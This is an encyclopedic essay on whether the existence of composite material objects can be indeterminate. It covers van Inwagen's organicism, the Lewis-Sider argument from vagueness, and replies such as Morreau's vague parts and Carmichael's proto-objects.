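# Indeterminate existence: theories on which it can be unsettled whether a composite object exists

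## What does it mean for the existence of a composite object to be indeterminate?

Existence is indeterminate when there is no settled fact about whether the world contains a thing of some kind. Philosophers discuss this mostly for material objects and their parts. Someone building a chair from pieces of wood passes through stages at which the pieces are neither plainly separate nor plainly joined. Some philosophers hold that it may then be unsettled whether the pieces make up anything at all, and that this is not due to gaps in our knowledge or imprecision in our language. Peter van Inwagen accepted a view of this kind in *Material Beings* (1990), and Elizabeth Barnes and Robert Williams later developed a general theory of worldly indeterminacy that allows it. David Lewis and Theodore Sider argued that existence cannot be unsettled, and concluded that any things, however scattered, make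 up a further thing.

### When do some things make up a further thing?

The relation between the pieces of wood and the chair is composition. Some things compose an object when all of them are parts of it, no two of them overlap (that is, share a part), and every part of the object overlaps at least one of them. *When Are Objects Parts?* (van Inwagen 1987) adopts this definition. The bricks of a brick house compose the house in this sense, and so do its atoms and, if such halves exist, its northern and southern halves. The object that some things compose is called their composite, or fusion.

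Van Inwagen's special composition question is the question of under what conditions composition occurs. He also put it in practical terms, asking what one would have to do to get some non-overlapping objects to compose something. An answer cannot use notions like "part" and "whole", since "get them to have a fusion" would be no help. But it need not explain what composition is, just as one can know that a number has a reciprocal exactly when it is not zero without knowing what a reciprocal is.

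Universalists hold that any objects that do not overlap have a fusion, an object that they compose. On this view, something consists of your nose and the Eiffel Tower, to use an example from *The Argument from Vagueness* (Korman 2010). Nihilists hold that objects never compose anything. They think the world contains only simples, which are things without proper parts, and that where we seem to see a chair there are only simples in a chair-like arrangement. The common-sense view is that objects sometimes compose something and sometimes don't, which is called restricted composition. Markosian (1998) pointed out in *Brutal Composition* that both universalism and nihilism conflict with ordinary belief, since nihilism does away with stars and bicycles and universalism adds countless objects that nobody would have thought to list.

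Anyone who holds that things sometimes compose something must say when they do. If things compose something whenever they touch, then two people who shake hands create a new object shaped like two people shaking hands, which van Inwagen found unbelievable. He did not offer a better answer in 1987, but he thought that any plausible one would name a causal relation of roughly this sort, such as touching or being fastened, and that such relations have no exact boundaries. For example, when a piece of chalk lands on a table, the contact between them is at bottom an interaction between continuous electromagnetic fields. If two observers dated its beginning to neighbouring millionths of a second, it is hard to see how one could be right and the other wrong.

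### The chair and the table

One example in Castillo-Gamboa's *The Argument from Determinate Vagueness* is a borderline case of composition. You are building a chair from some pieces of wood. When you started, there were only the pieces, and when you finish, there will be a chair. No turn of a screw in between seems to be the moment at which a new object appears, and at some stage it seems neither determinate that the pieces compose something nor determinate that they do not.

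In the other, you built a table yesterday and are now working one piece of it loose. At some stage it is unsettled whether that piece is still part of the table. It is therefore unsettled whether all the original pieces, including the loose one, compose anything, so this too is a borderline case of composition. But the table's existence need not be in doubt, even though it is unsettled which parts it has.

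The two cases differ in whether the number of things is settled. Suppose there are five pieces in each case, and we ignore anything smaller than a piece and, apart from the table, anything that only some of the pieces might compose. In the table case there are six things, the five pieces and the table, whether or not the loose piece is part of the table. In the half-built chair case there are five things if the pieces compose nothing and six if they compose something. Sider's argument relies on cases like the chair, where the number of things depends on whether composition occurs.

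### Ignorance, language or the world

Van Inwagen gives the example of John, who is 5 feet 11½ inches tall. Suppose there is no definite answer to whether John is tall. This reference uses "indefiniteness" for the general phenomenon of such borderline cases, whatever explains them. In *Metaphysical Vagueness and Metaphysical Indeterminacy*, Eklund distinguishes epistemic, semantic and metaphysical indeterminacy, any of which might be the explanation.

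On the epistemic view, indeterminacy is ignorance. There is an exact height at which people become tall, and John is on one side of it, but we cannot find out which. On the semantic view, English speakers have never fixed the rules for "tall" tightly enough to decide John's case, though John himself is perfectly definite. Van Inwagen thought this obviously right for "tall", and Lewis thought it right for all indeterminacy. Lewis's example was the Australian outback, where there are many regions with exact borders, none with a fuzzy one, and nobody has chosen which of them "the outback" names. If neither account works, the indeterminacy is metaphysical. Sud's *Quantifier Variance, Vague Existence, and Metaphysical Vagueness* starts from the slogan that metaphysical indeterminacy lies in what there is, rather than in our descriptions or knowledge of it.

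Most writers use "vague" for every kind of indeterminacy, and so speak of "vague existence" and "the argument from vagueness". *Indeterminacy and Vagueness* (van Inwagen 2009) applies the word only to predicates and their constituents, and treats vagueness as the semantic kind of indeterminacy.

Whatever the source of the indeterminacy, the operator "determinately" marks the claims that are settled. It is indefinite whether John is tall when he is neither determinately tall nor determinately not tall. Castillo-Gamboa assumes that whatever is determinately true is true, and that if a determinately true claim determinately implies another, the other is determinately true too.

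Many theories explain the operator using precisifications, which are admissible ways of making everything precise. For "tall", one sharpened meaning is *being at least 180 cm tall*, another is *being at least 181 cm tall*, and so on, and none of these is determinately what the word means. A woman of two metres is tall on every sharpening, so she is determinately tall. A man of 180.5 cm is tall on some and not on others, so he is a borderline case. If men are lined up by height in steps of a millimetre, each sharpening has a cut-off somewhere in the row. It is therefore determinate that there is a shortest tall man in the row, although no man is determinately that man. The semantic theorist can therefore accept that there is a cut-off and still deny that it falls at any particular place. In the theory of Barnes and Williams, the precisifications are complete possible worlds instead of sharpened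 meanings, but the operator works in the same way.

### The mark of indeterminate existence

It is often indeterminate whether there is something of a certain kind because the word for that kind is vague, not because anything's existence is indeterminate. Suppose that Socrates is the wisest person there is, and that he is only borderline wise. Then it is indeterminate whether anyone is wise, even though Socrates certainly exists, because "wise" neither clearly applies to him nor clearly fails to. *Music and Vague Existence* (Friedell 2017) takes this example from van Inwagen and adds that it is indeterminate whether South Dakota has a big city, because Sioux Falls is a borderline big city.

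Cases like these obey a principle. With ∇ for "it is indeterminate whether" and ∃ for "there is", it runs

∇∃xFx → ∃x∇Fx

Friedell, following van Inwagen and Katherine Hawley, takes indeterminate existence to be any violation of the principle that if it is indeterminate whether there is an F, then there is something of which it is indeterminate whether it is an F. In such a case, it is indeterminate whether there is an F, but no existing thing is a borderline F.

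Van Inwagen's clearest illustration is a universe that contains nothing material except two one-foot cubes in borderline contact. If things compose something exactly when they touch, it is unsettled whether this universe contains anything larger than a one-foot cube. If the cubes have a fusion, it is definitely larger. If they have none, every object there is definitely no larger than a one-foot cube. So nothing is a borderline case of being larger than a one-foot cube, although it is unsettled whether something is larger. Van Inwagen chose this predicate carefully, because a vague word like "chair" could itself be the source of the uncertainty. Someone unsure whether a half-built chair is present may only be unsure whether the word applies. Asking whether anything present weighs as much as all the pieces together avoids that problem.

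Whether a case counts as indeterminate existence also depends on what else one believes in. Friedell borrows Hawley's example of a hamster dying on a mat. At some point it is indeterminate whether there is still a hamster there. Most people will say that something on the mat is a borderline hamster and a borderline corpse, which is no more troubling than the case of Socrates. Van Inwagen does not believe in corpses, only in simples arranged as a corpse would be, so for him there is nothing on the mat to be the borderline hamster.

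The scope of the indeterminacy operator also matters. "It is indeterminate whether there is something that these pieces compose" is a *de dicto* claim about whether there is such a thing. "There is something such that it is indeterminate whether it exists" is a *de re* claim about a particular object, and it sounds absurd, since if there is such an object, it exists. In 1987 van Inwagen could make sense of a vague "there is" only by imagining a realm of non-existent objects with a blurred border, and he rejected such objects as self-contradictory. Hawley (2002), in *Vagueness and Existence*, replied that vague existence doesn't deserve its bad reputation, because the modest kind that theories of composition involve needs no non-existent objects. Korman makes the same point by rejecting the inference from the *de dicto* claim to the *de re* one. This answers one charge of incoherence but leaves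 open how a fact about what there is could be unsettled.

### The argument from vagueness

Lewis set out the argument in a few paragraphs of *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), and Sider (1997), in *Four Dimensionalism*, gave it a more careful form. In outline it runs:

1. If composition is restricted, then it is sometimes indefinite whether composition occurs.
2. If it is sometimes indefinite whether composition occurs, then it is sometimes indefinite what exists.
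3. It is never indefinite what exists.

Therefore composition is not restricted. Either all pluralities of things have a fusion or none do, and Lewis and Sider chose "all".

The borderline cases in the premises have to be like the half-built chair, because nothing about existence would follow from the first premise if they were like a table with a loose piece. The second premise relies on the fact that cases like the half-built chair make it unsettled how many things there are. The third relies on the idea that an unrestricted "there is" cannot have alternative meanings.

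Lewis defended the first premise by appealing to people's reasons for restricting composition. We believe in fusions of things that are close together, stick to each other, act jointly and stand out from their surroundings. Each of these features comes in degrees, and how to weigh them against each other is also indefinite, so a restriction that respected them would have to be vague. Merricks (2005), in *Composition and Vagueness*, objected that few defenders of restricted composition reason this way. They start from what they think exists (cats, people) and what they think doesn't (the fusion of all noses and ice sculptures), and they may have no view about which features make the difference.

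Sider's version needs only a series of cases, and does not depend on anyone's reasons or on a formula for when composition occurs. His own series runs from the particles that now make up part of his body to the same particles after his cremation, scattered across the Milky Way. The assembly of the chair gives another, if we divide it into stages so close together that each hardly differs from the next in distance, fastening, joint movement or anything else that might bear on composition. At the first stage the pieces determinately compose nothing, and at the last they determinately compose something. Suppose that no stage is borderline. Then, since the series is finite, some stage at which the pieces determinately compose nothing is immediately followed by one at which they determinately compose something. But the two stages may differ only in that one particle is 0.0000001 nanometres out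 of place, to use Sider's figure, and it is very hard to believe that so small a difference determines whether an object exists, so some stage is borderline.

A sharp line for "bald" would be arbitrary too, but Korman notes that the oddity would lie in how the word got its meaning. There is nothing strange about the property of having 100,000 hairs or fewer. A sharp line in the chair series would be an oddity in the world, because there would be one more object on one side of the line than on the other and nothing to explain why. The usual response to puzzles about gradual series is to say that there is a borderline region in the middle, but the third premise rules that out here. This is why Sider insists that his argument is not "just another Sorites", meaning another version of the ancient puzzle about how many grains make a heap.

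Markosian and Merricks still accept the sharp line. Markosian holds that whether things compose something is a brute fact, one that does not hold in virtue of any other. He thinks composition no more depends on distance and fastening than handedness depends on height, so a sharp line should surprise us no more than a left-hander next to a right-hander in a row of people arranged by height. Merricks instead grounds the line in causal powers. He holds that every composite object has causal powers that its parts, working together, lack, and that it is never vague whether such a power is present. His example is that if composites whistled and simples were silent, we could hear where the line fell. Both replies show that a small difference in spacing proves little unless composition depends on spacing. But Markosian has to give up the expectation that there is a reason why the finished chair exists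 and the heap of wood composes nothing, and Merricks needs a power that cannot be present to a degree. Someone who believes in the chair because its pieces hold together and bear weight as one can use neither reply, because holding together is a matter of degree.

One can also accept that there are borderline stages but deny that they unsettle what exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Objects* (2011) describes this view using a hammer whose head is only just going onto its handle. In this example, a "proto-hammer" definitely exists where the head and handle are, but it is indefinite whether they compose it or it has no parts at all. On such a view, the half-built chair is like the table with the loose piece after all.

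The remaining response is to reject the third premise and allow existence to be indeterminate. Castillo-Gamboa thinks this response ultimately fails, but he calls it the most popular way of resisting the argument and lists van Inwagen, Hawley, Barnes and Korman among those who take it. They disagree about what is unsettled when existence is indeterminate. Barnes holds that "there is" itself has more than one precisification, while Korman denies this but still thinks it can be indeterminate how many things there are.

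## Why does van Inwagen accept that existence can be indeterminate?

Van Inwagen accepts indeterminate existence because his answer to the special composition question leads to it. In *Material Beings* he holds that some things compose something if and only if their activity constitutes a life or there is only one of them. The second condition covers simples, each of which trivially composes itself. On his view every other material object is an organism, a position the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls organicism. Because lives have no exact beginnings or ends, he concludes that it is sometimes unsettled whether an organism exists.

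### Life as the condition for composition

A life, in this sense, is a self-sustaining event that consists of the joint activity of many simples. *More van Inwagen* (2001) adds that a life must be reasonably well individuated and must be "jealous", meaning that the activity of the same things never constitutes two different lives. Mancin reports in *On the Problem of Vague Existence* that van Inwagen leaves the exact definition to biologists. Something is a proper part of an organism when it is caught up in the organism's life.

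Few composite objects pass this test. Nolan (2010), in *Metaphysical Language, Ordinary Language and Peter van Inwagen's Material Beings*, lists some of the things it rules out: cups, clouds, mountains, benzene molecules, dead bodies and planets. A person may have electrons and perhaps cells as parts, but no hands and no brain. Nolan adds that hardly any metaphysicians accept this. Van Inwagen's cases of indeterminate existence have to involve living things. The half-built chair isn't one of them, because the pieces of wood compose nothing at any stage, so even the finished chair doesn't exist.

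Van Inwagen could have avoided indeterminate existence by accepting universalism, but he thinks universalism is false. His argument, which *More van Inwagen* sets out premise by premise, starts from the fact that living things replace their matter. Suppose, to simplify, that all the atoms that composed you ten years ago still exist and that none of them is in you now. If universalism is true, those atoms still compose something, wherever they are now. Van Inwagen argues that a universalist must take this to be the same thing they composed before, namely you. But different atoms compose you now, so he concludes that universalism is false.

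To support the step to "the same thing", he considers some blocks that are far apart and moving fast relative to one another. If universalism is true, the blocks compose something. This object lasts either for an instant or as long as the blocks do, since any lifespan in between would be arbitrary. If it lasts only an instant, then the exact relative positions of an object's parts are essential to it, which van Inwagen denies. He concludes that the object lasts as long as the blocks do, however they move, and that whatever your old atoms composed likewise lasts as long as those atoms do.

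A universalist can resist by allowing the same atoms to compose two things at once, one that lasts as long as the atoms and another that lasts only while they are suitably arranged. Universalists can also reply, as van Inwagen acknowledged, that objects extend through time as they extend through space, with different temporal parts at different times. On this view, your old atoms made up only one temporal part of you.

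Van Inwagen could also have avoided indeterminate existence by accepting nihilism, the view that there are no composite objects, but he takes it as given that he exists and that he is an organism made of atoms. He must then restrict composition, and he does so by holding that several objects compose something only when their activity constitutes a life.

### Borderline lives

Suppose someone eats a spoonful of sugar. A carbon atom in the sugar is not part of her at first, but some hours later it may be in one of her cells. Nothing about digestion determines the instant at which the atom joins in her life, so for a while it is indeterminate whether the atom is part of her. As with the table and its loose piece, her own existence is not in doubt.

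An organism's existence is unsettled only when it is unsettled whether there is a life at all. Mancin uses the example of Matthew, a monkey who lived for about fifty years in the eighteenth century. If someone named the exact instant at which Matthew began to exist, we could ask why the conditions for his existence did not already hold a nanosecond earlier, and there seems to be no good answer. The same is true of the end of his life. Around those times, some simples definitely exist, but it is unsettled whether they compose an organism.

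Mancin infers that existence is vague directly from the vagueness of parthood, but the sugar atom example shows that vague parthood alone is not enough. Van Inwagen also needs cases in which it is borderline whether there is a life at all.

Those borderline lives make existence indeterminate on van Inwagen's criterion only if the activity of the simples, and not just our word for it, fails to settle whether they compose anything. Van Inwagen thinks that "tall" is merely an imprecise word, and someone might say the same of "life", on the grounds that there are many sharp notions of life and biologists have never chosen between them. But how many things there are in the world does not depend on which notion biologists choose. If composition matched one of the sharp notions exactly, existence would be determinate, even though van Inwagen had used an imprecise word to say when composition occurs.

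### The sensible theory of indeterminacy

In 2009 van Inwagen named the view he opposed the "sensible theory" of indeterminacy. On this theory, when a sentence is neither determinately true nor determinately false, the only reason is that the conventions of language have not fully fixed the meaning of something in it. It treats the meaning of a predicate as a set of instructions for applying it, and instructions that cover every case are practically impossible to write.

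Some predicates consist entirely of logical vocabulary, such as "x = y" and "x exists", which amounts to "something is identical with x". These predicates come with no instructions for drawing boundaries, so they have no boundaries that could be blurred. The sensible theorist infers that neither identity nor existence has borderline cases. There is also a more direct argument that existence has none. An object has to be there to be a borderline case of anything, and if it is there, it exists.

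The sensible theorist adds an argument about sets. If existence had borderline cases, it would be indeterminate whether certain sets were empty or had one member. If identity had borderline cases, it would be indeterminate whether certain sets had one member or two. The sensible theorist thinks both are impossible. Van Inwagen replies that in a case of indeterminate identity, either there is no set containing just the things in question, or it is indeterminate whether that set has one member or two. He could presumably say something similar about existence. If it is indeterminate whether some simples compose an organism, then either there is no set of the organisms they compose, or it is indeterminate whether that set is empty.

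If the sensible theory is right, "there is an F" can be indeterminate only when something is a borderline F. This is the earlier principle ∇∃xFx → ∃x∇Fx, and the theory gives a reason to believe it. The principle fits the case of Socrates and "wise" very well, but not van Inwagen's two blocks.

### The two blocks

Purely for illustration, van Inwagen assumes that objects compose something exactly when they are in contact, an answer to the special composition question that he had rejected in 1987. Twenty blocks scattered on a floor then compose nothing, but they compose a tower once a child has stacked them. His example again involves two cubes in borderline contact, this time as blocks drifting together in otherwise empty space. Van Inwagen argues that, given what physicists knew about the structure of matter well before quantum mechanics, there must be a moment *t* as the blocks come together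 when it is indeterminate whether they are in contact. He then asks whether anything larger than either block exists at *t*.

The sentence "there exists something larger than either block" is indeterminate at *t*. It is not definitely true, because that would require it to be definite that something has both blocks as parts, and therefore that the blocks are in contact. It is not definitely false either, because that would require the blocks to be definitely not in contact.

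The sensible theorist now needs something that is a borderline case of being larger than either block. As with the cubes, there is no such thing, because the blocks and any parts they have are definitely not larger, and a fusion of the blocks definitely would be. No one can assert anything about the fusion either, since it is not determinately true at *t* that there is one. Van Inwagen concludes that if this little world is possible, the sensible theory is wrong.

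Van Inwagen doesn't think contact is the condition for composition, but the argument would work with any condition that has borderline cases. We could replace the blocks with simples whose activity is on the verge of constituting a life, and ask whether anything is heavier than the heaviest of them.

But many philosophers would deny that the world he describes is possible. Universalists think the blocks have a fusion wherever they are, so the sentence is true at *t*, while nihilists think it is false. Markosian and Merricks can say there is a sharp line somewhere, even if not where contact begins. Others would say that something definitely exists at *t* but is only a borderline composite of the blocks. None of them has to accept that the sentence is indeterminate. So the example refutes the sensible theory only for those who already think that composition depends on a condition with borderline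 cases, and that whenever the condition is borderline, so is the existence of a further thing.

### Why "indeterminate" and not "vague"

Van Inwagen says that existence can be indeterminate, but he refuses to call it vague. In his usage, a predicate is vague if it has possible borderline cases, and he agrees with the sensible theorist that "exists" has none. Calling existence vague would suggest that there could be borderline existents, objects somewhere between being and not being. When he calls existence indeterminate, he means only that for some descriptions, such as "larger than either block", "there is something of this description" can be indeterminate without any borderline case to explain it. He thinks it plausible that at *t* it is indeterminate whether there is a borderline existent, but he denies that it could ever be determinately true that there is one.

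In *Material Beings*, van Inwagen uses this distinction to reply to Lewis, who had asked what this thing could be if its existence only "sort of is so, and sort of isn't". Van Inwagen answers that the question depends on inferring the *de re* claim from the *de dicto* one, an inference that he and Korman both reject, so there is no "this thing" for Lewis to ask about. Mancin objects that van Inwagen misread Lewis, whose argument never relied on that inference. Lewis argued that we can ask whether some things have a fusion using only precise words, including "there is". Van Inwagen's answer does fit the wording of Lewis's question, but Mancin is right that it doesn't address this argument.

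In the 2009 paper, van Inwagen argues that quantifiers and connectives have no semantic values, so it is a category mistake to call them either vague or precise. He allows that Lewis may have meant something more sensible, that a sentence beginning "there is something" can be indeterminate only because of the predicate that follows. He offers the two blocks as a counterexample to that claim. Since a word without a semantic value does not have several candidate values either, van Inwagen can agree with Lewis that the indeterminacy does not come from the words "there is", but he denies that it has to come from words at all.

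### A logic with three values

Van Inwagen's logic gives every sentence one of three values: 1 for determinate truth, 0 for determinate falsity and ½ for neither. The operator DET stands for "it is determinate whether", and INDET for "it is indeterminate whether", which is the ∇ of the principle above. For complete sentences, van Inwagen gives this table:

| p | not-p | DET p | INDET p |
|---|---|---|---|
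| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

DET p has the value 1 even when p is determinately false, because there is then a definite answer to whether p is true. DET p is therefore weaker than "determinately p", which requires p to be true.

The table has no rules for "there is". Van Inwagen had given some in chapter 19 of *Material Beings*, which Mancin reports. They distinguish full objects, which definitely exist, from borderline objects, of which it is indeterminate whether they exist. The extension of a predicate contains the objects to which it definitely applies, and its frontier contains those to which it neither definitely applies nor definitely fails to apply. A borderline object goes where it would belong if it turned out to exist. The value of "something is G" is then

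- 1 if the extension of G contains a full object,
- 0 if the extension and the frontier of G are both empty,
- ½ in every other case.

These rules give the result that van Inwagen wants for the two blocks. At *t* the blocks are full objects and their fusion is a borderline object. Let G be "larger than either block". The fusion would definitely be larger, so it is in the extension of G, and the frontier is empty. The extension contains a borderline object but no full object, so "something is G" has the value ½, and "it is indeterminate whether something is G" has the value 1. But "there is something of which it is indeterminate whether it is G" has the value 0, because nothing is in the frontier. The principle ∇∃xFx → ∃x∇Fx therefore has a true antecedent and a false consequent in this case.

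The principle fails less severely with other predicates. Suppose neither block is at all bulky and their fusion would be a borderline case of "bulky". The frontier then contains one borderline object, and the principle leads from a sentence with value 1 to one with value ½.

Van Inwagen speaks of borderline objects even though he rejects borderline existents. Mancin explains that he used them only for their "heuristic value", and that the phrase really describes a set of simples that neither definitely compose something nor definitely fail to. In 2009 van Inwagen defended a similar way of talking in his logic of indeterminate identity. He pointed out that textbooks of modal logic invite students to think of certain members of a model as things that do not actually exist but exist in other possible worlds. He considers this nonsense, but useful, because it helps students follow the formal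 definitions. A formal semantics is meant to sort arguments into valid and invalid ones. Examples and informal argument have to persuade people that the idea behind it makes sense.

So the three values do not explain what indeterminate existence is, and van Inwagen did not think they described it accurately either. In his view existence, like composition, comes in continuous degrees, and a fully satisfactory logic would need as many values as there are real numbers, though three are enough for a counterexample to the principle.

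Bivalence, the classical principle that every sentence is either true or false, fails as soon as a sentence can have the value ½. According to Mancin, van Inwagen also gives up excluded middle for claims about existence. The table shows why. If p has the value ½, so does not-p. The usual three-valued rule gives "p or q" the higher of the values of p and q, so "p or not-p" has the value ½ too. At *t*, then, one could not even assert that there either is or isn't something larger than either block. Where identity is indeterminate, van Inwagen also rejects some inferences that look safe.

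Other accounts of indeterminacy avoid these losses. If "tall" has many sharp meanings, John is either tall or not tall on each of them, so excluded middle still holds. Barnes and Williams also keep it for metaphysical indeterminacy. Van Inwagen says at the start of *Material Beings* that he adheres to standard logic "as an ideal" and violates it only in extreme cases. These cases turn out to be existence, parthood and identity, and they are not rare, because every organism is constantly taking in and losing matter.

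### The cost argument

Van Inwagen admits that indeterminate existence is a mystery. We understand indeterminacy to some degree when it comes from loosely drawn boundaries, but indeterminate existence can't be explained that way. He accepts it because he thinks any carefully worked-out metaphysics of the material world will either include cases of it or have even more mysterious consequences. A metaphysics without indeterminate existence may imply, for example, that you and I do not exist, or that it is necessarily determinate, for every material thing and every moment, whether that thing exists at that moment.

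This claim is about every possible theory of matter, so a single example cannot establish it. Van Inwagen supports it by surveying rival answers in *Material Beings*, so the claim is only as strong as his verdicts on those answers.

Universalism with temporal parts gives van Inwagen the most trouble. On this view every fusion has an exact beginning and end, which he finds unpalatable. But a universalist can explain why these boundaries don't seem exact. Many fusions begin at slightly different times around Matthew's birth, and nobody has settled which of them "Matthew" names. Van Inwagen objects that each of us would then essentially have an exact lifespan, perhaps 81 years, 14 days, 11 hours, 53 minutes and eight and a half seconds. He concedes that one can avoid this by denying that there is a fact about which of a thing's properties are essential to it, but he finds that idea more mysterious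 than indeterminate identity. In 1987 he had said that he found the four-dimensional view of objects unintelligible. Lewis thought the same of indeterminate existence, so comparing how mysterious the two ideas are will not persuade anyone who shares the other side's view of what is intelligible.

The objection that nihilism denies your existence and mine faces a different problem. Van Inwagen holds that there are no chairs, but that ordinary people still speak truly when they say that there are two chairs in the next room. Nolan suggests that he must be reading the sentence loosely, so that it is true as long as particles are arranged in a certain way. A nihilist can likewise say that it is loosely true that you and I exist. Van Inwagen will insist that he exists strictly speaking. That is hard to deny, but many people would also insist that the chairs they sit on exist strictly speaking.

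He also points out that nobody really understands self-reference, consciousness, time or free will, and that we don't deny that they exist for that reason. But we are aware of consciousness and time before we have any theory of them, whereas the main reason to believe in indeterminate existence is a theory of when things compose something. The closest we have to direct evidence is the beginning or end of a life like Matthew's. But Matthew's death, like that of Hawley's hamster, supports indeterminate existence only for someone who already doesn't believe in corpses.

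## Can composition be vague while existence stays determinate?

The second premise of the argument from vagueness, that indefinite composition leads to indefinite existence, seems right for the half-built chair. But several philosophers deny it even in that case. They accept that it can be unsettled whether the pieces compose something, and hold that it is still settled how many things there are.

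### Counting concrete things

Korman reconstructs Sider's case for the premise using a hammer head and a handle. Suppose neither has parts of its own, and the only material objects in the universe are these two and anything they compose. When the head is only partly on the handle, it seems unsettled whether there are two objects or three.

In logical vocabulary, "there are exactly two concrete things" becomes

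∃x∃y(Cx ∧ Cy ∧ x ≠ y ∧ ∀z(Cz → (z = x ∨ z = y)))

To say that there are exactly two concrete things is to say "There are two different concrete things, and for every thing, if it is concrete, it is identical to the first or the second." If it is unsettled whether there are two concrete things or three, this sentence has no settled truth value. Someone who traces all vagueness to vague words must then find a vague word in it. "And", "if" and "or" seem precise. So does identity, because nothing in the example is a borderline case of being identical to the head or to the handle. Sider argued that "there is" and "every" are precise too. The vagueness of "part" doesn't help, because the sentence doesn't contain that word.

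That leaves the predicate C, for "concrete". Without it, "there are exactly two things" would be false however many hammers there were, because there are infinitely many numbers and sets. Korman treats "concrete" as shorthand for "not a number, not a set, not a proposition, and so on". The argument works only if nothing can be a borderline case of any of these categories.

Philosophers who accept the Barcan formula, ◇∃xFx → ∃x◇Fx, have to exclude a further, surprising category of things from what counts as "concrete". The formula has the same shape as the principle ∇∃xFx → ∃x∇Fx, but with possibility (◇) in place of indeterminacy (∇). Korman has no sister but could have had one, so the formula implies that there is something that could have been his sister. If people could not have had different parents, no actual woman could have been his sister. Defenders of the formula therefore believe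 in non-existent women, merely possible women, or actual things that have no location but could have been women. These have to be excluded because there are presumably infinitely many of them.

But the head and handle could compose something, so by the same formula there is something that they could compose. While the head is partly on the handle, this thing may be a borderline case of being merely possible, or of having a location. "Concrete" is then vague after all. The number of concrete things is unsettled, but only because something that definitely exists is borderline concrete. Someone who already believes in merely possible objects can easily accept this reply, but the case of the half-assembled hammer is a weak reason to start believing in them.

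Others doubt that we can count "things" without specifying a kind, such as hammers or pieces of wood. *But What Kind of Thing is a 'Fusion'?* raises the related objection that Sider's use of "concrete object" already presumes that any arrangement of matter forms a unit. If we have to count by kinds, the word for the kind may well be vague. Yet van Inwagen's question whether anything is larger than either of his two blocks is easy to understand, even though it doesn't mention a kind.

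Korman thinks the claim that there are exactly two concrete things can be vague even if every word in it is precise, just as "Kripke is a kangaroo" is false although no single word makes it false. He suggests that the claim might be vague because it is vague whether the head and handle compose something. This reply accepts indeterminate existence, which can be avoided only by finding a third object that definitely exists.

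### Vague parts in a world of definite objects

When only the parts of something are in doubt, as with the table with the loose piece, it is easy to find a definite object. Morreau (2002), in *What Vague Objects Are Like*, imagines a cat, Tibbles, with a whisker that is about to drop off, so it is unsettled whether the whisker is part of her. Tibbles minor is an object just like Tibbles except that the whisker is definitely not part of it. Morreau argues that the whisker and Tibbles minor definitely compose something, Tibbles major, which definitely has the whisker as a part. It is unsettled only whether they compose Tibbles.

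He gives a formal model in which each vague object has a precise counterpart on every way of sharpening all boundaries at once. With W for the whisker and T for the rest of the cat, the counterparts are:

| Object | Sharpening without the whisker | Sharpening with the whisker |
|---|---|---|
| Tibbles minor | T | T |
| Tibbles | T | T and W |
| Tibbles major | T and W | T and W |

One object is definitely part of another if, on every sharpening, its counterpart lies within the other's counterpart. The whisker is therefore definitely part of Tibbles major, definitely not part of Tibbles minor, and neither definitely part of Tibbles nor definitely not part of it. Tibbles, Tibbles major and Tibbles minor all definitely exist, and they are definitely distinct because no two rows of the table are the same.

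Morreau's model keeps most of the standard theory of parts, but he has to give up the classical principle that one thing is a proper part of another exactly when it and some remainder, which shares no part with it, together make up the whole. This principle ties parthood to existence, composition and identity. It fails in his model because those three are always definite while parthood is not.

However, in Morreau's model any things at all have a fusion, so the pieces of the chair would compose something even while they lay in a heap. Anyone who restricts composition needs a different reply, one that allows it to be unsettled whether the pieces compose anything.

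Donnelly (2009) argues in *Mereological Vagueness and Existential Vagueness* that the connection between indeterminate composition and indeterminate existence is much less clear-cut than philosophers often assume. They assume that if it is indeterminate which collections of objects have fusions, it immediately follows that it is indeterminate what objects there are. One possibility that she and Lynne Rudder Baker discuss relies on eternalism, the view that past and future things exist just as present things do. If someone is going to finish the hammer, then a future hammer exists, and we can say that it is unsettled whether the head and handle already compose it. Either way, there are three things: the head, the handle and the hammer.

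Korman objects that the carpenter might stop halfway and throw the pieces away. Then there is never a hammer, so an eternalist who uses this reply must say that the pieces definitely composed nothing, even if they were arranged exactly like the pieces of a half-assembled hammer that someone later finished. This is like saying that a patch of paint can be borderline red only if it was once definitely red or will be. Baker accepts this consequence, while Donnelly does not commit herself. Avoiding it requires the additional object to exist already when the assembly is half done.

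### The proto-chair

Carmichael (2011), in *Vague Composition Without Vague Existence*, holds that there is always such an object. His example is a group of simples not quite unified enough to definitely compose a cloud. He thinks there is definitely a "proto-cloud" there, related to the simples as the proto-hammer in the Stanford Encyclopedia's example is to its head and handle.

He wants to keep both restricted composition and the view that every vague sentence contains an expression with several precisifications. He also agrees with Sider that "there is" has only one meaning when we use it for absolutely everything. So, like van Inwagen's sensible theorist, he accepts the principle ∇∃xFx → ∃x∇Fx. If it is vague whether the simples have a fusion, there must be something, the proto-cloud, of which it is vague whether it is their fusion.

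In the case of the half-built chair, the object would be a proto-chair. It is vague whether the five pieces are parts of it, whether it has any proper parts at all, and whether it is a chair. But it definitely exists, so there are six things, and there will still be six when the chair is finished. The proto-chair becomes the chair, as a protostar becomes a star. If the chair replaced it instead, it would be vague when that happened. The same account applies to van Inwagen's two blocks. When their contact is borderline, a proto-object already extends over both, so something larger than either block definitely exists.

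This answer depends on the proto-object having a definite size. According to Carmichael, if all the pieces are equally loose, the proto-chair occupies exactly the region they jointly fill. If one leg is much looser than the rest, the proto-chair may be more like Kilimanjaro, which definitely has a location, although no exact region is definitely that location. Either way, a piece of wood can lie wholly inside the proto-chair's region without definitely being part of the proto-chair.

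One might object that a thing spread over several separated places must have a part in each. Carmichael replies that this assumes what he denies. Being "partly" in a place can mean having a part there or occupying a larger region that includes the place, and he holds that the proto-cloud is partly in each place only in the second sense. Philosophers who believe in extended simples likewise hold that an object can fill a region with many subregions without having proper parts.

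The weight of the proto-chair is harder to explain. If a piece of a table is loose enough to be a borderline part, it is unsettled whether the table's weight includes it. Yet the proto-chair is supposed to have the location and mass of its pieces, all of which are borderline parts. Carmichael answers that a thing inherits such properties from its borderline parts when it has no definite parts. So the proto-chair's weight is settled by five loose pieces, even though a single piece just as loose makes the table's weight unsettled. The rule gives the right results, but it is hard to see any other reason to believe it.

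### Where the additional object begins

Carmichael agrees with common sense that scattered things have no fusion, so there is no proto-chair while the pieces lie in a heap. Later there definitely is one. Since existence is never vague on his view, the series from heap to chair must have a first stage with six things. This looks like the sharp cut-off that the argument from vagueness was supposed to exclude.

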